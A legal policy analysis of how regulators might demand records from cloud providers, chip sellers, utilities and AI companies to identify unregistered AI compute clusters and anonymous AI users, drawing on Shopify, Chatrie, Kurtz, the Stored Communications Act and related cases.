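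Better communication might have prevented the dispute. In January 2023, the CRA sent Shopify a letter asking what records the company held, mainly for a separate request on behalf of foreign tax authorities. Shopify never replied in writing. The two sides met in February, and the CRA sent its draft two months later without discussing the wording. Justice Régimbald found that the CRA had not properly understood Shopify's business and had failed to follow up. He also found that Shopify could have been much more forthcoming, since it first revealed in its court evidence that it held relevant information about merchants who used its checkout and payment services.

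Neither side had a legal duty to cooperate, so this did not decide the case, but it did affect the costs. The judge awarded Shopify C$45,000, about an eighth of what the company said it had spent on this application.

Refusals like this are rare. Torys' *Federal Court denies Minister of National Revenue's Request for Data* (2025) counts Hydro-Québec as the first, and the Shopify decision and a companion case about a request from Australia as the next two. Four months after the Shopify decision, the same court let the CRA demand records about users of Dapper Labs, which sells digital collectibles.

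Broad wording is less of a problem when the authority can name its main target. In September 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal ordered the accounting firm Zeifmans to give the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) records about three people under audit and any entities "otherwise connected" to them. Legal 500's *CRA Requirement For Information And Compliance Orders* (2026) reports that the judges held that a demand is not invalid just because the recipient has to interpret it. Miller Thomson's *No Judicial Authorization Needed When CRA Targets Named Taxpayers* (2026) explains that whether the CRA needs a judge's permission beforehand depends on whose compliance it wants to check. Here it was checking the three named people, so it needed none. Under a similar law, an AI regulator that knew one person behind a cluster could pursue that person's shell companies more easily than a regulator that had only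 a description.

### Irrelevant records

Even when an authority has identified a clear group and has a good reason to ask, it is not entitled to everything in the record-holder's files. The US Supreme Court set this limit in a 1924 case in which the Federal Trade Commission had demanded all the letters and telegrams that the American Tobacco Company exchanged with its wholesale customers in a year. Justice Holmes objected to "fishing expeditions into private papers" and required the Commission to show some ground for thinking that the papers contained evidence. Later courts became more lenient, and under *Morton Salt* the information need only be reasonably relevant. A demand now usually fails on this ground only if it goes well beyond the subject of the investigation. John Doe summonses are again an exception, because the IRS must tailor them narrowly.

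In the Shopify case, the judge had already decided to refuse the application, but he also considered its purpose to help future applicants. He accepted that the CRA wanted to check whether merchants had paid their taxes, but it had offered no evidence that it intended to check the taxes of their employees and contractors. It seemed to want those people's names only to learn more about the merchants, and the Act allows such a demand only to verify the compliance of people in the group. *Roofmart* did not help the CRA, because the CRA had asked for these names deliberately and had not collected them by accident.

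This reasoning could create a problem for an AI regulator. If a shell company rents a warehouse full of chips, the most useful name in the landlord's records may be a site manager's. The manager has no duty to register anything but knows who does. A law modelled on the Canadian wording might not let the regulator ask for that name. Lawmakers could avoid this by expressly allowing requests for records that help identify the person who must register.

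Under EU law, an authority must need the data it demands, which is a stricter test than relevance. In case C-175/20, decided in February 2022, the Latvian tax authority wanted information about everyone who had advertised a car on a classified-advertising website run by a company called SS. It requested the text of each advertisement, the price, the car's chassis number and the seller's telephone number. The request first covered about seven weeks of advertisements in the summer of 2018. If SS did not restore the authority's direct access to the data, it would have to send a new batch every month, with no end date.

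The EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applied to the request. The regulation allows a tax authority to ask for data about everyone who advertises in one section of a website, but only if the authority has a clear legal basis and a specific purpose. The authority cannot gather personal data in a general and indiscriminate way, collect more than it needs, or cover a longer period than necessary. It must also show that it tried to limit the request, for instance by considering whether it could target particular advertisements. The court left it to the Latvian judges to decide whether the request met these conditions.

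An EU regulator enforcing a registration law could probably justify asking a cloud provider which customers rented more than a given number of chips, for how long and at which site. It would struggle to justify requesting those customers' training data or the contents of their chatbot conversations, since neither would show whether a cluster was large enough to register. A standing request for each month's new customers would need its own justification and regular review.

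### Excessive burden

The CRA had given Shopify 60 days to comply, but Shopify told the court that it would need almost a decade. It had three analysts who handled such requests, usually for one or a few shops at a time, and estimated that each account would take them at least five minutes. For 200,000 accounts, its lowest reading of "hundreds of thousands", the work would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years for one person working full-time. All three analysts would need nearly three years, even if they worked on nothing else.

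The estimate assumes that an analyst deals with each account separately. A large software company might well be able to write a program that extracts most of the information at once, and it might reasonably assign more than three people to the work. But the CRA did not question Shopify's witnesses about the estimate or present any evidence of its own, so Justice Régimbald accepted it and found the demand disproportionate. An authority that expects a technology company to raise this objection should probably present evidence from an engineer.

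He did not think the burden alone would have justified refusing the whole demand. If the group had been clear, he would have been inclined to limit the CRA to items similar to those in the companion case: the shop's trading and legal names, contact names, a telephone number, an e-mail address, a postcode, a web address and total revenue. The CRA could have applied again if it needed more. He would also have removed the social insurance numbers and the "store type", because no evidence showed that Shopify held either. He warned, however, that giant companies should not be able to use their complexity to escape an investigation.

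Authorities and record-holders often settle such problems before a judge has to. When the CRA sought customer records from the Rona chain of hardware stores, it cut its request from 19 items to three and from 85 stores to 57. It first sought records about every customer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinsquare, but after negotiations it accepted records about customers with at least $20,000 in their accounts or in total deposits, plus the 16,500 largest accounts by trading volume.

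US courts tend to be less sympathetic to complaints about the burden of complying. In 1977, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *FTC v. Texaco* that companies should expect some burden, and that courts should not narrow a demand unless compliance threatens to seriously disrupt the company's normal operations. Eight years of work might seriously disrupt a small firm, but a company of Shopify's size would find that harder to prove.

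Burden should matter less in most searches for AI clusters because the groups are smaller. Suppose a chip distributor has 300 large buyers. Shopify's highest estimate for an account that also needs a manual search for identity documents was 20 minutes. At that rate, the distributor would need 100 hours. The burden would be greater if a regulator asked a cloud provider for detailed logs of how every chip had been used.

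#### Keeping the data while the courts decide

Evidence can also be lost during a long dispute. Shopify deletes personal data from accounts that have been inactive for two years, so it was deleting some of the records the CRA wanted while the agency appealed. Nearly seven months after the refusal, an appeal judge ordered the company to keep the data until the appeal is over (Goyette, 2025, *Minister of National Revenue v. Shopify Inc*).

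The CRA had known about the deletion policy since January 2024 and waited almost two years, without explanation, before asking for such an order. Goyette wrote that this delay made it difficult to rule in the CRA's favour. She still granted the order because deleting the records would harm the public's interest in enforcing tax law, whatever the CRA's conduct. Shopify had not put a figure on the cost of storing the extra data. She limited the order to the kinds of information the lower court had suggested it might have approved, and sped up the appeal.

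In April 2026, *CRA Information Requests* (Kreklewetz, 2026) described the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. The appeal could therefore still change the lower court's account of what makes a group ascertainable.

An AI regulator would have even more reason to ask for records to be preserved at once. A cloud provider may keep invoices for years but delete technical logs within weeks, and those logs may be the only evidence of what an account was doing.

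### How to define a group of AI operators

| Definition of the group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| "Anyone who uses your servers to develop advanced AI" | The provider may not know what its customers are developing |
| "All your business customers" | The group is clear but has no connection with an AI rule |
| "Everyone associated with an account that rented more than 1,000 chips" | It could include employees and contractors, and has no dates |
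| "Each customer that contracted to use at least 1,000 listed AI chips at the same time, at sites in this country, between 1 January and 30 June 2026" | The group is clear, but the regulator still needs a duty that applies to clusters of about this size |

A workable definition uses facts the record-holder already records for its own purposes, such as how many chips it rented out or delivered, instead of labels such as "frontier developer". The regulator should therefore list the chip models it means and write a separate definition for each kind of record-holder.

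The definition also has to specify the quantity, place and period. "More than 1,000 chips" could mean 1,000 at once or 1,000 different chips over a year, and only the first necessarily describes a large cluster. The place could be where the customer is registered, where it receives its bills or where the chips are. If the law covers physical clusters, the regulator should use the chips' location and specify the date they were there, to avoid the confusion over addresses in the Shopify case.

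The regulator must then state who counts as the customer. The simplest choice is the person or company that signed the contract. If the regulator also wants the names of the people who own or control that company, it should request them separately and explain how they will help identify whoever has the duty to register. It should not use phrases such as "associated with" to cover everyone who might be of interest.

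Finally, the threshold must be tied to the underlying duty, as the German marketplace threshold was to value added tax. If the law requires registration from 1,000 chips upwards, the definition in the last row matches it exactly. If registration begins at 10,000, most of the customers covered by the definition would have no duty to register, and the regulator would have to justify the lower number, perhaps with evidence that operators were splitting orders among several suppliers.

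The regulator can check much of this wording with the record-holder before making the demand. It can ask, without revealing whom it suspects, which fields a customer database contains and how far back the records go. Asking might still prompt the record-holder to warn its customers, so the regulator may want a preservation order first.

How much more a regulator must show depends on the country. A US agency with authority over AI clusters could probably use the definition in the last row without suspecting any of the customers. Under a law like Canada's, a judge would also ask whether the regulator really intended to check that these customers had registered. German courts would expect a concrete reason for the inquiry, such as a gap between the number of chips imported and the number declared. EU privacy law would require the regulator to show that it needed each category of personal data.

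## Do the people in the records have privacy rights of their own?

A demand can expose things that people reasonably consider private even if it is clear, relevant and easy to comply with. The European Union deals with this through data protection law, as in the Latvian case. In the United States, the main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If obtaining a record counts as a search, investigators looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. If not, an administrative subpoena is normally enough. US courts have mostly drawn this line in cases about banks, telephones and household electricity, so it applies to AI computing records only by analogy.

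### The third-party doctrine

Under the third-party doctrine, the Constitution generally does not protect the privacy of records that people voluntarily give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating untaxed whiskey subpoenaed a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because anyone who reveals their affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will tell the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone customer dials.

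Congress responded to *Miller* in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and let them object before the bank hands over their records. But the law covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it does not protect shell companies.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them, since phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. The Court left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

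### The Chatrie ruling

The US Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a mobile phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to reveal which phones were near a place at a given time. A geofence warrant is a type of reverse search, which starts from a place, a word or an activity and asks a company which users match it.

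Google held the data because hundreds of millions of people had switched on a feature called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including outside the circle.
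3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to matter. She reasoned that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment applies from the start of an intrusion, not only once it goes too far. The government also argued that users had chosen to turn the feature on. Kagan replied that Google had prompted them repeatedly without explaining how often it would record their location, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in.

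The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. As in *Carpenter*, it distinguished the limited information in bank and telephone records from a detailed history of someone's movements. It also compared Location History to e-mails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. This comparison supports protecting other files in the cloud, but the Court ruled only on location data. Justice Alito objected in dissent that bank records can also reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, and that the majority had given no clear way to tell which records *Miller* still covers.

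The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the search was reasonable, which depends on whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each step. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful because the warrant let the police choose whose data to examine further. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether anyone can write a valid geofence warrant. It adds that the evidence against Chatrie will probably remain admissible because the police relied on their warrant in good faith.

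An agency cannot avoid these rules by calling its demand a subpoena. *Carpenter* rejected the view that an order to produce documents can never be a search, and *Chatrie* repeated the point. Jackson's opinion also suggests a weakness in releasing records in stages. If the records are protected, a regulator that starts with anonymous data may still need a judge to approve how it chooses whom to identify.

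### What is left of the Harper ruling?

James Harper, whose Coinbase records the IRS obtained, lost his constitutional claims in 2024, before *Chatrie*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit compared Coinbase's transaction logs and account statements to the bank records in *Miller*. It distinguished *Carpenter*, reasoning that financial records reveal less than location data, that nobody needs a cryptocurrency exchange to take part in modern life, and that Coinbase records a transaction only when a customer chooses to make it. It also held that the number of other customers affected made no difference to Harper's expectation of privacy.

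*Chatrie* weakens the argument about choice, because the government made much the same argument about Location History and lost. The majority also refused to make privacy depend on how many people use a feature. But the comparison with bank records still holds, because Coinbase took part in the transactions and created the records for its own business, as a bank does. Harper would probably still lose today, though on narrower reasoning.

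Harper also argued that the records were his property, but the First Circuit rejected this because he had not identified any law that made them his. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch accepted a similar argument about Location History, which users could edit, export and delete, but no other justice joined his opinion. Even under his view, a cloud customer would have a better claim to its own files than to the provider's invoices.

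The First Circuit also held that Harper had no constitutional right to be told about the summons, relying on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that an agency may subpoena a third party without notifying the person it is investigating. *Chatrie* did not address that question. Cloud customers who want to be notified of an unnamed-person demand for their records would therefore usually have to rely on a statute or their contract with the provider.

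### From invoices to model weights

| Cloud record | Does the Fourth Amendment protect the customer? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing name and chip-hours | Very probably not | *Miller* is settled law; applying it to chip-hours is an inference |
| Access logs | Usually not | Appeals courts agree on internet addresses; logs that track a phone are uncertain |
| Workload measurements | Probably not, if the provider already makes them | Inference |
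| Stored code, data and model weights | Probably yes | Strong support for e-mails and documents; inference for model weights |

A cloud provider has to count chip-hours to charge for them, much as a bank has to record deposits. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an analysis of US constitutional limits on AI computing rules, concludes that such usage records probably have no Fourth Amendment protection. *Chatrie* came later but does little to change this, since an invoice for chips doesn't record a person's movements. Many large customers will also be companies, and the Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals.

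Access logs show when someone used an account and from which internet address. Lu notes that several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in these addresses. A log could still raise the *Chatrie* problem if the customer signed in from a phone, because a long series of addresses might show roughly where they went. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking only for the addresses used on a few relevant dates.

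Workload measurements, such as power use and chip activity, are harder to classify. They look like ordinary business records if the provider already makes them, but a customer could argue that they reveal the content of its work.

The answer might also change if the government ordered a provider to look for something new. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. Lu compares this to scanning for images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them, so several appeals courts have treated companies that scan voluntarily as private parties. A law that made cloud providers inspect customers' files for dangerous training runs would be much closer to a government search. The distinction matters less for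 chip-hours, because customers probably have no protected privacy in them.

Stored files have the strongest protection. In *Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep their privacy in e-mails stored by an internet provider, and *Chatrie* now supports the same conclusion for documents. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will protect a broad range of personal data in the cloud, but stresses that this is a possible result of the reasoning and not yet the law. Source code and training data are closely comparable to documents. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also files that a customer creates and controls, although they may reveal little about anyone's private life.

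Some courts may resist a wide reading. Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That ruling could also affect reverse searches of chatbot prompts.

### What may a US cloud provider disclose?

Even where the Constitution does not protect customers, a statute may. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public messaging services or "computer storage or processing services". The quoted phrase fits a company that rents out AI chips, although Congress wrote it decades before the AI cloud industry existed. The Act does not cover chip sellers, landlords or electricity suppliers.

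A provider covered by the Act cannot voluntarily give the government a customer's files or account records, with some exceptions. These include when the customer consents, when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and when the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. A vague suspicion that a customer is training a dangerous model would probably not be enough.

The process the government needs depends on what it wants:

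| Information | Process |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times, network addresses, length and types of service | Administrative subpoena |
| Other records about the customer, such as detailed usage logs | Court order based on specific facts in a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| Stored files and messages | In practice, a warrant |

The last row simplifies the statute, whose text still allows the government to obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. *Warshak* held that obtaining e-mails this way, without a warrant, is unconstitutional, and *Chatrie* makes the practice even harder to defend.

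The first row covers most of what a regulator needs to identify a customer, and the regulator does not have to notify the customer. That row does not clearly cover chip-hours, though a regulator could argue that they reflect the types of service used and the length of each session. If a court disagreed, the regulator would need one of the processes in the second row. These are designed for criminal investigations, so a regulator enforcing a registration duty with only civil penalties might not be able to use them.

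The regulator could try asking only for the names of customers who had used more than 1,000 chips at once. The provider would check its own usage logs and hand over only the names. But the answer would still tell the regulator roughly how much computing each named customer had used, so the provider might object that the request was a way around the Act. The Act is unclear on this point, but Congress could settle it by adding the amount of computing a customer used to the information that a subpoena can obtain.

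The Act also reduces the risk that logs will disappear. Without a judge's approval, a government body can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks a subpoena, order or warrant, and can extend this for another 90 days. This would have helped in a dispute like the Shopify case, although 180 days would not have covered the whole appeal.

### Encrypted workloads

A warrant for a customer's files may achieve little if the provider cannot read them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers keep their own encryption keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data during processing so that the cloud company cannot see it.

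Lu argues that customers who use these tools have a particularly strong claim to privacy because they have taken deliberate steps to keep others out, like someone who locks a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never prevented the government from translating a text it obtained lawfully. Lu answers that an outsider can learn a language but cannot normally guess an encryption key. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important, because the Court protected users' location data even though Google could read it.

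Lu's more ambitious argument is that a law forcing providers to build a way into encrypted workloads may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts have held that some computer code is speech. In Lu's view, a provider forced to write decryption software would have to express a position on privacy that contradicts its promises to customers. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, because a general backdoor would expose many harmless customers, while developers with something to hide could add their own encryption or split up their work.

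A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never fully resolved the dispute.

The best reply is that decryption software performs a task and does not express an opinion. Courts already distinguish functional code from expressive code, as Lu acknowledges. Nobody would read software running inside a provider's data centre as a statement of the company's views, and the company could still criticise the law in public. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that officials with legal authority can intercept calls. But that law generally does not make a company decrypt messages when it lacks the key, so it is a better precedent for requiring access than for banning customer-held keys.

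This reply seems stronger than Lu's free-speech argument, but it does not answer the objection that a backdoor would be too broad and easy to avoid. A regulator that only wants to identify an operator should rarely need a backdoor, because encryption does not hide the name on the account or the number of chips. Lu thinks that requiring providers to report such facts would probably be constitutional. Requiring them to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously would be riskier, because they would have to give an opinion.

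### Electricity records

Courts' privacy concerns about electricity use mostly involve homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the device showed only heat and the agents never went inside.

In 2018, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to the city of Naperville, Illinois, whose public utility recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search because the readings could show when people were at home and which appliances they were using. But it found the search reasonable because the city collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police had easier access to them.

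Other courts have been more willing to treat electricity records as ordinary business records. In 2012, a federal appeals court enforced a subpoena from the US Drug Enforcement Administration to an Alaskan electricity cooperative for records about three homes. The decision came before *Carpenter*, and the agency had specific addresses.

Police in Sacramento, California, went much further, asking the public electricity supplier several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for high use or patterns that might indicate cannabis growing. According to the EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers helped bring the case, the supplier passed on more than 33,000 tips over the programme's life. A county judge found that the programme violated a state privacy statute and ordered it to end. The judge ruled that regular searches of whole postcodes, without any report or other evidence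 of a particular crime, were not an "ongoing investigation" that could justify disclosure. But the judge rejected a separate claim under the search and seizure clause of California's constitution.

An AI regulator would be doing something similar if it asked an electricity supplier to search every account for the steady load of a data centre. Even good evidence that 5,000 chips were missing would not connect them with any particular customer. The regulator would have a stronger case if it asked only about very large sites. A site drawing 7 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 6,000 average American homes, so a threshold of even 1 megawatt should exclude ordinary households and avoid most of the concerns in *Kyllo* and Naperville. State law would still determine how far a utility must protect its business customers' data.

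### The record-holder's own rights

A cloud company or landlord can also object on its own behalf, even when its customers have no constitutional claim. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that required them to keep records about their guests and show those records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court did not question the duty to keep the records.

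A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers could therefore require them to keep identity records, but probably could not let inspectors demand those records on the spot and punish anyone who delayed. The Court suggested that an administrative subpoena would be enough, provided the hotel could challenge it before complying. The Court has allowed exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but it refused to add hotels, so the government would have difficulty arguing that cloud computing qualifies for one.

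A demand that is far too broad may be unlawful even if the company has a chance to object. In 2018, New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar companies to hand over monthly data about everyone who offered short-term lets in the city, including names, addresses and earnings. In *Airbnb v. New York* (2019), a federal judge temporarily blocked the law. He accepted that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in their customer records, and found that collecting them in bulk, without suspicion or any real attempt to limit the request, was probably unreasonable. The parties settled in 2020, and the city adopted a narrower reporting rule.

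A monthly list of every cloud customer would face a similar objection. A list limited to customers with enough chips to trigger a registration duty would be easier to defend, especially since the Supreme Court in 1974 upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions. The Airbnb decision is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

Record-holders can cite their customers' privacy, as well as their own interests, when they contest a demand for records. JD Supra's *Federal Courts Push Back* describes three cases in which healthcare providers contested administrative subpoenas for patients' names, social security numbers and medical charts. The courts applied the *Powell* test. A similar challenge to a demand for chip invoices would be harder to win, because invoices are far less sensitive.

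State demands may also interfere with people's freedom to associate. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges in Federal Court* explains that the Supreme Court's *First Choice* ruling gives organisations a clearer path to federal court in such cases. That case concerned donor records. The ruling would probably do little for an ordinary cloud provider, whose customers have only a supplier in common. But it might help volunteers who train a model together and want to keep their membership private.

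## Can regulators unmask anonymous AI users and publishers of models?

Anonymous users and anonymous publishers leave evidence in different places. The company that runs a chatbot holds its users' prompts and the model's responses, which outsiders normally cannot see. When someone publishes a model, a software tool or a website under a pseudonym, a regulator can examine it, then ask the host, the payment firm or the company that sold the web address who the publisher is. In the United States, publishers have a stronger claim than most users to a constitutional right to speak anonymously. Courts developed nearly all of the relevant rules for search engines, message boards and political groups, so they apply to AI mostly by analogy.

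### From a prompt to a person

If investigators already know the account, as in the hospital case, the AI company only has to look it up and report the name, e-mail address and payment details. Under its government data policy, OpenAI (2026) accepts a US subpoena for these details but requires a warrant for prompts and responses.

In a reverse search of prompts, investigators give the company a range of dates and a sentence they believe somebody typed, or a passage they believe the model wrote. The company searches its stored conversations and lists the matching accounts, and the investigators ask who owns them. They might try this in the hospital case if they had not identified an account but had recovered an unusual fragment of the malicious software and believed a chatbot had written it.

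To identify a user from the text of a prompt or response, the company has to search the conversations of people nobody suspects. The more distinctive the text, the fewer of them appear in the results. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in a million of them asked a particular question in a given week, the search would return 800 accounts, and many might belong to students, journalists or security researchers. A search for a long, unusual response might return only one account.

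Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and responses are the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act, so the government needs a warrant to get them. Courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and some have treated search queries as contents. She also mentions the legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that the Act probably does not authorize reverse searches at all.

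If she is right, a regulator with only civil powers could learn who owns a known account but would have to rely on criminal investigators to search everyone's prompts. Failing to register a cluster would justify such a search only if the legislature had made that failure a crime.

### The first known warrant

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported on a case that Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been pursuing for about a year. Its agents wanted to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and responses. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek. The prompt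 had nothing to do with the crime, but it was unusual enough to distinguish its sender from other users.

The agents obtained a warrant for data on whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long responses. OpenAI gave them a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the request properly narrow because the agents had evidence linking this one user to the site and the text was very unlikely to match anybody else. She contrasts it with a demand for data on everyone who searched for a street address, which might expose an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

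Accounts differ on whether the warrant sought identifying information. Pfefferkorn, quoting Brewster, says the agents requested names, addresses and payment data, among other things. Gizmodo reports that they did not ask for identifying information because they believed they had already identified the suspect from remarks about military work, past homes and a favourite restaurant. Pfefferkorn's account of the request is more specific and probably more reliable. But if the agents already had a name, the case is weak evidence that a prompt can unmask someone investigators cannot find by other means.

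Two disputes that became public in 2026 involved known users. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Pfefferkorn notes that the agency could specify the account. In a private lawsuit, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because the records were legal research for the case (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). No second reverse prompt warrant appears to have become public by early December 2026.

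### How often do governments ask?

The AI companies' own reports show demand growing quickly from a low base.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for prompts and responses | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
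| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page total 794 requests, about eleven times as many as 18 months earlier. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 per cent of requests for account details and 83 per cent of requests for conversations. Anthropic disclosed data in response to seven of the 20 requests it received for account details and both requests for conversations. These figures exclude national security demands, which US companies can report only in broad ranges.

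Neither company counts reverse searches separately. OpenAI disclosed conversations from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests, so it cannot have answered many broad searches in that period.

OpenAI also requires each government request to "unambiguously identify" the account. It already had this rule when it answered the 2025 warrant, so it evidently accepts that a distinctive prompt can be enough. Under the same rule, a request for everyone who asked about a subject should fail. OpenAI (2026) warns private litigants that it may be unable to find an account from only a name, a telephone number or an internet address.

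A company can also make reverse searches impossible by storing less data. Pfefferkorn recounts that location-based warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received before Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them. Deleting conversations quickly would have a similar effect at an AI company, but investigators would also lose evidence about known suspects.

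### The Kurtz decision

The closest appellate ruling concerns a search engine. In 2016, police in Pennsylvania were investigating the abduction and rape of a woman at a remote house and had no suspect. They obtained a warrant for the internet addresses of anyone who had searched Google for her name or address in the week before the attack. Google reported that someone at one internet address had searched for her home twice a few hours before the attack. That led the police to John Kurtz, whose DNA matched evidence from the crime.

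Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld Kurtz's conviction in December 2025. Only three of the seven justices took the view that people have no privacy in their searches (*Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), though some accounts treat it as the holding of *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. A fourth agreed with them but declined to decide the question. Justice Wecht, writing for the three, reasoned that people choose to use a search engine and could look things up in a library instead. Donohue (2025), in dissent, concluded that users do have a reasonable expectation of privacy. The US Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument about choice for location data in *Chatrie*, which makes Wecht's reasoning harder to rely on.

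Other justices upheld the warrant because the police had probable cause. Kurtz's lawyers called the warrant a "shot in the dark" because nothing showed that the attacker had used Google. Digital rights groups compared it to searching every house in part of a town. Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, answered that police need only a fair probability of finding evidence, not a named suspect. Todd reasoned that the attacker had probably planned the crime, since the house was secluded and the victim's husband was working a night shift, and that people who plan things commonly use Google.

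Todd's reasoning would help investigators who have a distinctive prompt, but it is harder to apply to AI in general. State prosecutors told the court that Google handled 89 per cent of US searches, but someone who wrote malicious software with AI could have used any of several companies' models, or a downloaded model whose prompts no company ever received. Investigators would need some reason to think that a particular company had a record of the conversation.

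In *People v. Seymour* (2023), an arson case, Colorado's highest court had held that obtaining search terms was a seizure under the US Constitution and a search under the state constitution. Both courts relied on Google's terms of service but reached opposite conclusions about whether users keep any rights in their searches.

### Suing somebody without a name

Publishers are often easier to pursue through an ordinary lawsuit. US courts let a plaintiff sue "John Doe", ask permission to subpoena businesses that might know who Doe is, and add the real name later.

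Microsoft used this approach in December 2024, when it sued ten unknown people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen customers' access keys for Azure OpenAI, its service that sells access to OpenAI's models, and built tools that let others evade the safeguards and create abusive images. Because the keys belonged to paying customers, a demand for the account holders' names would have identified the victims.

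The court let Microsoft take control of a website that the group relied on. When the case became public in January 2025, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were, and some e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. On 27 February, ten weeks after suing, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of criminal investigations. The process took about seven months from when Microsoft noticed the abuse in July 2024. Few regulators could expect to work that quickly, because Microsoft already had the service's logs and the suspects helped to expose each other.

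San Francisco's case is closer to what a regulator would do. In August 2024, the city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The complaint named several companies and one individual the city had already traced, and listed the remaining operators as Does 1 to 50. In June 2025, the city announced a settlement with Briver, one of the named companies. By then, according to the city, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California, but it does not seem to have publicly named the Does. A regulator that mainly wants to stop a service may therefore succeed without unmasking everyone behind it.

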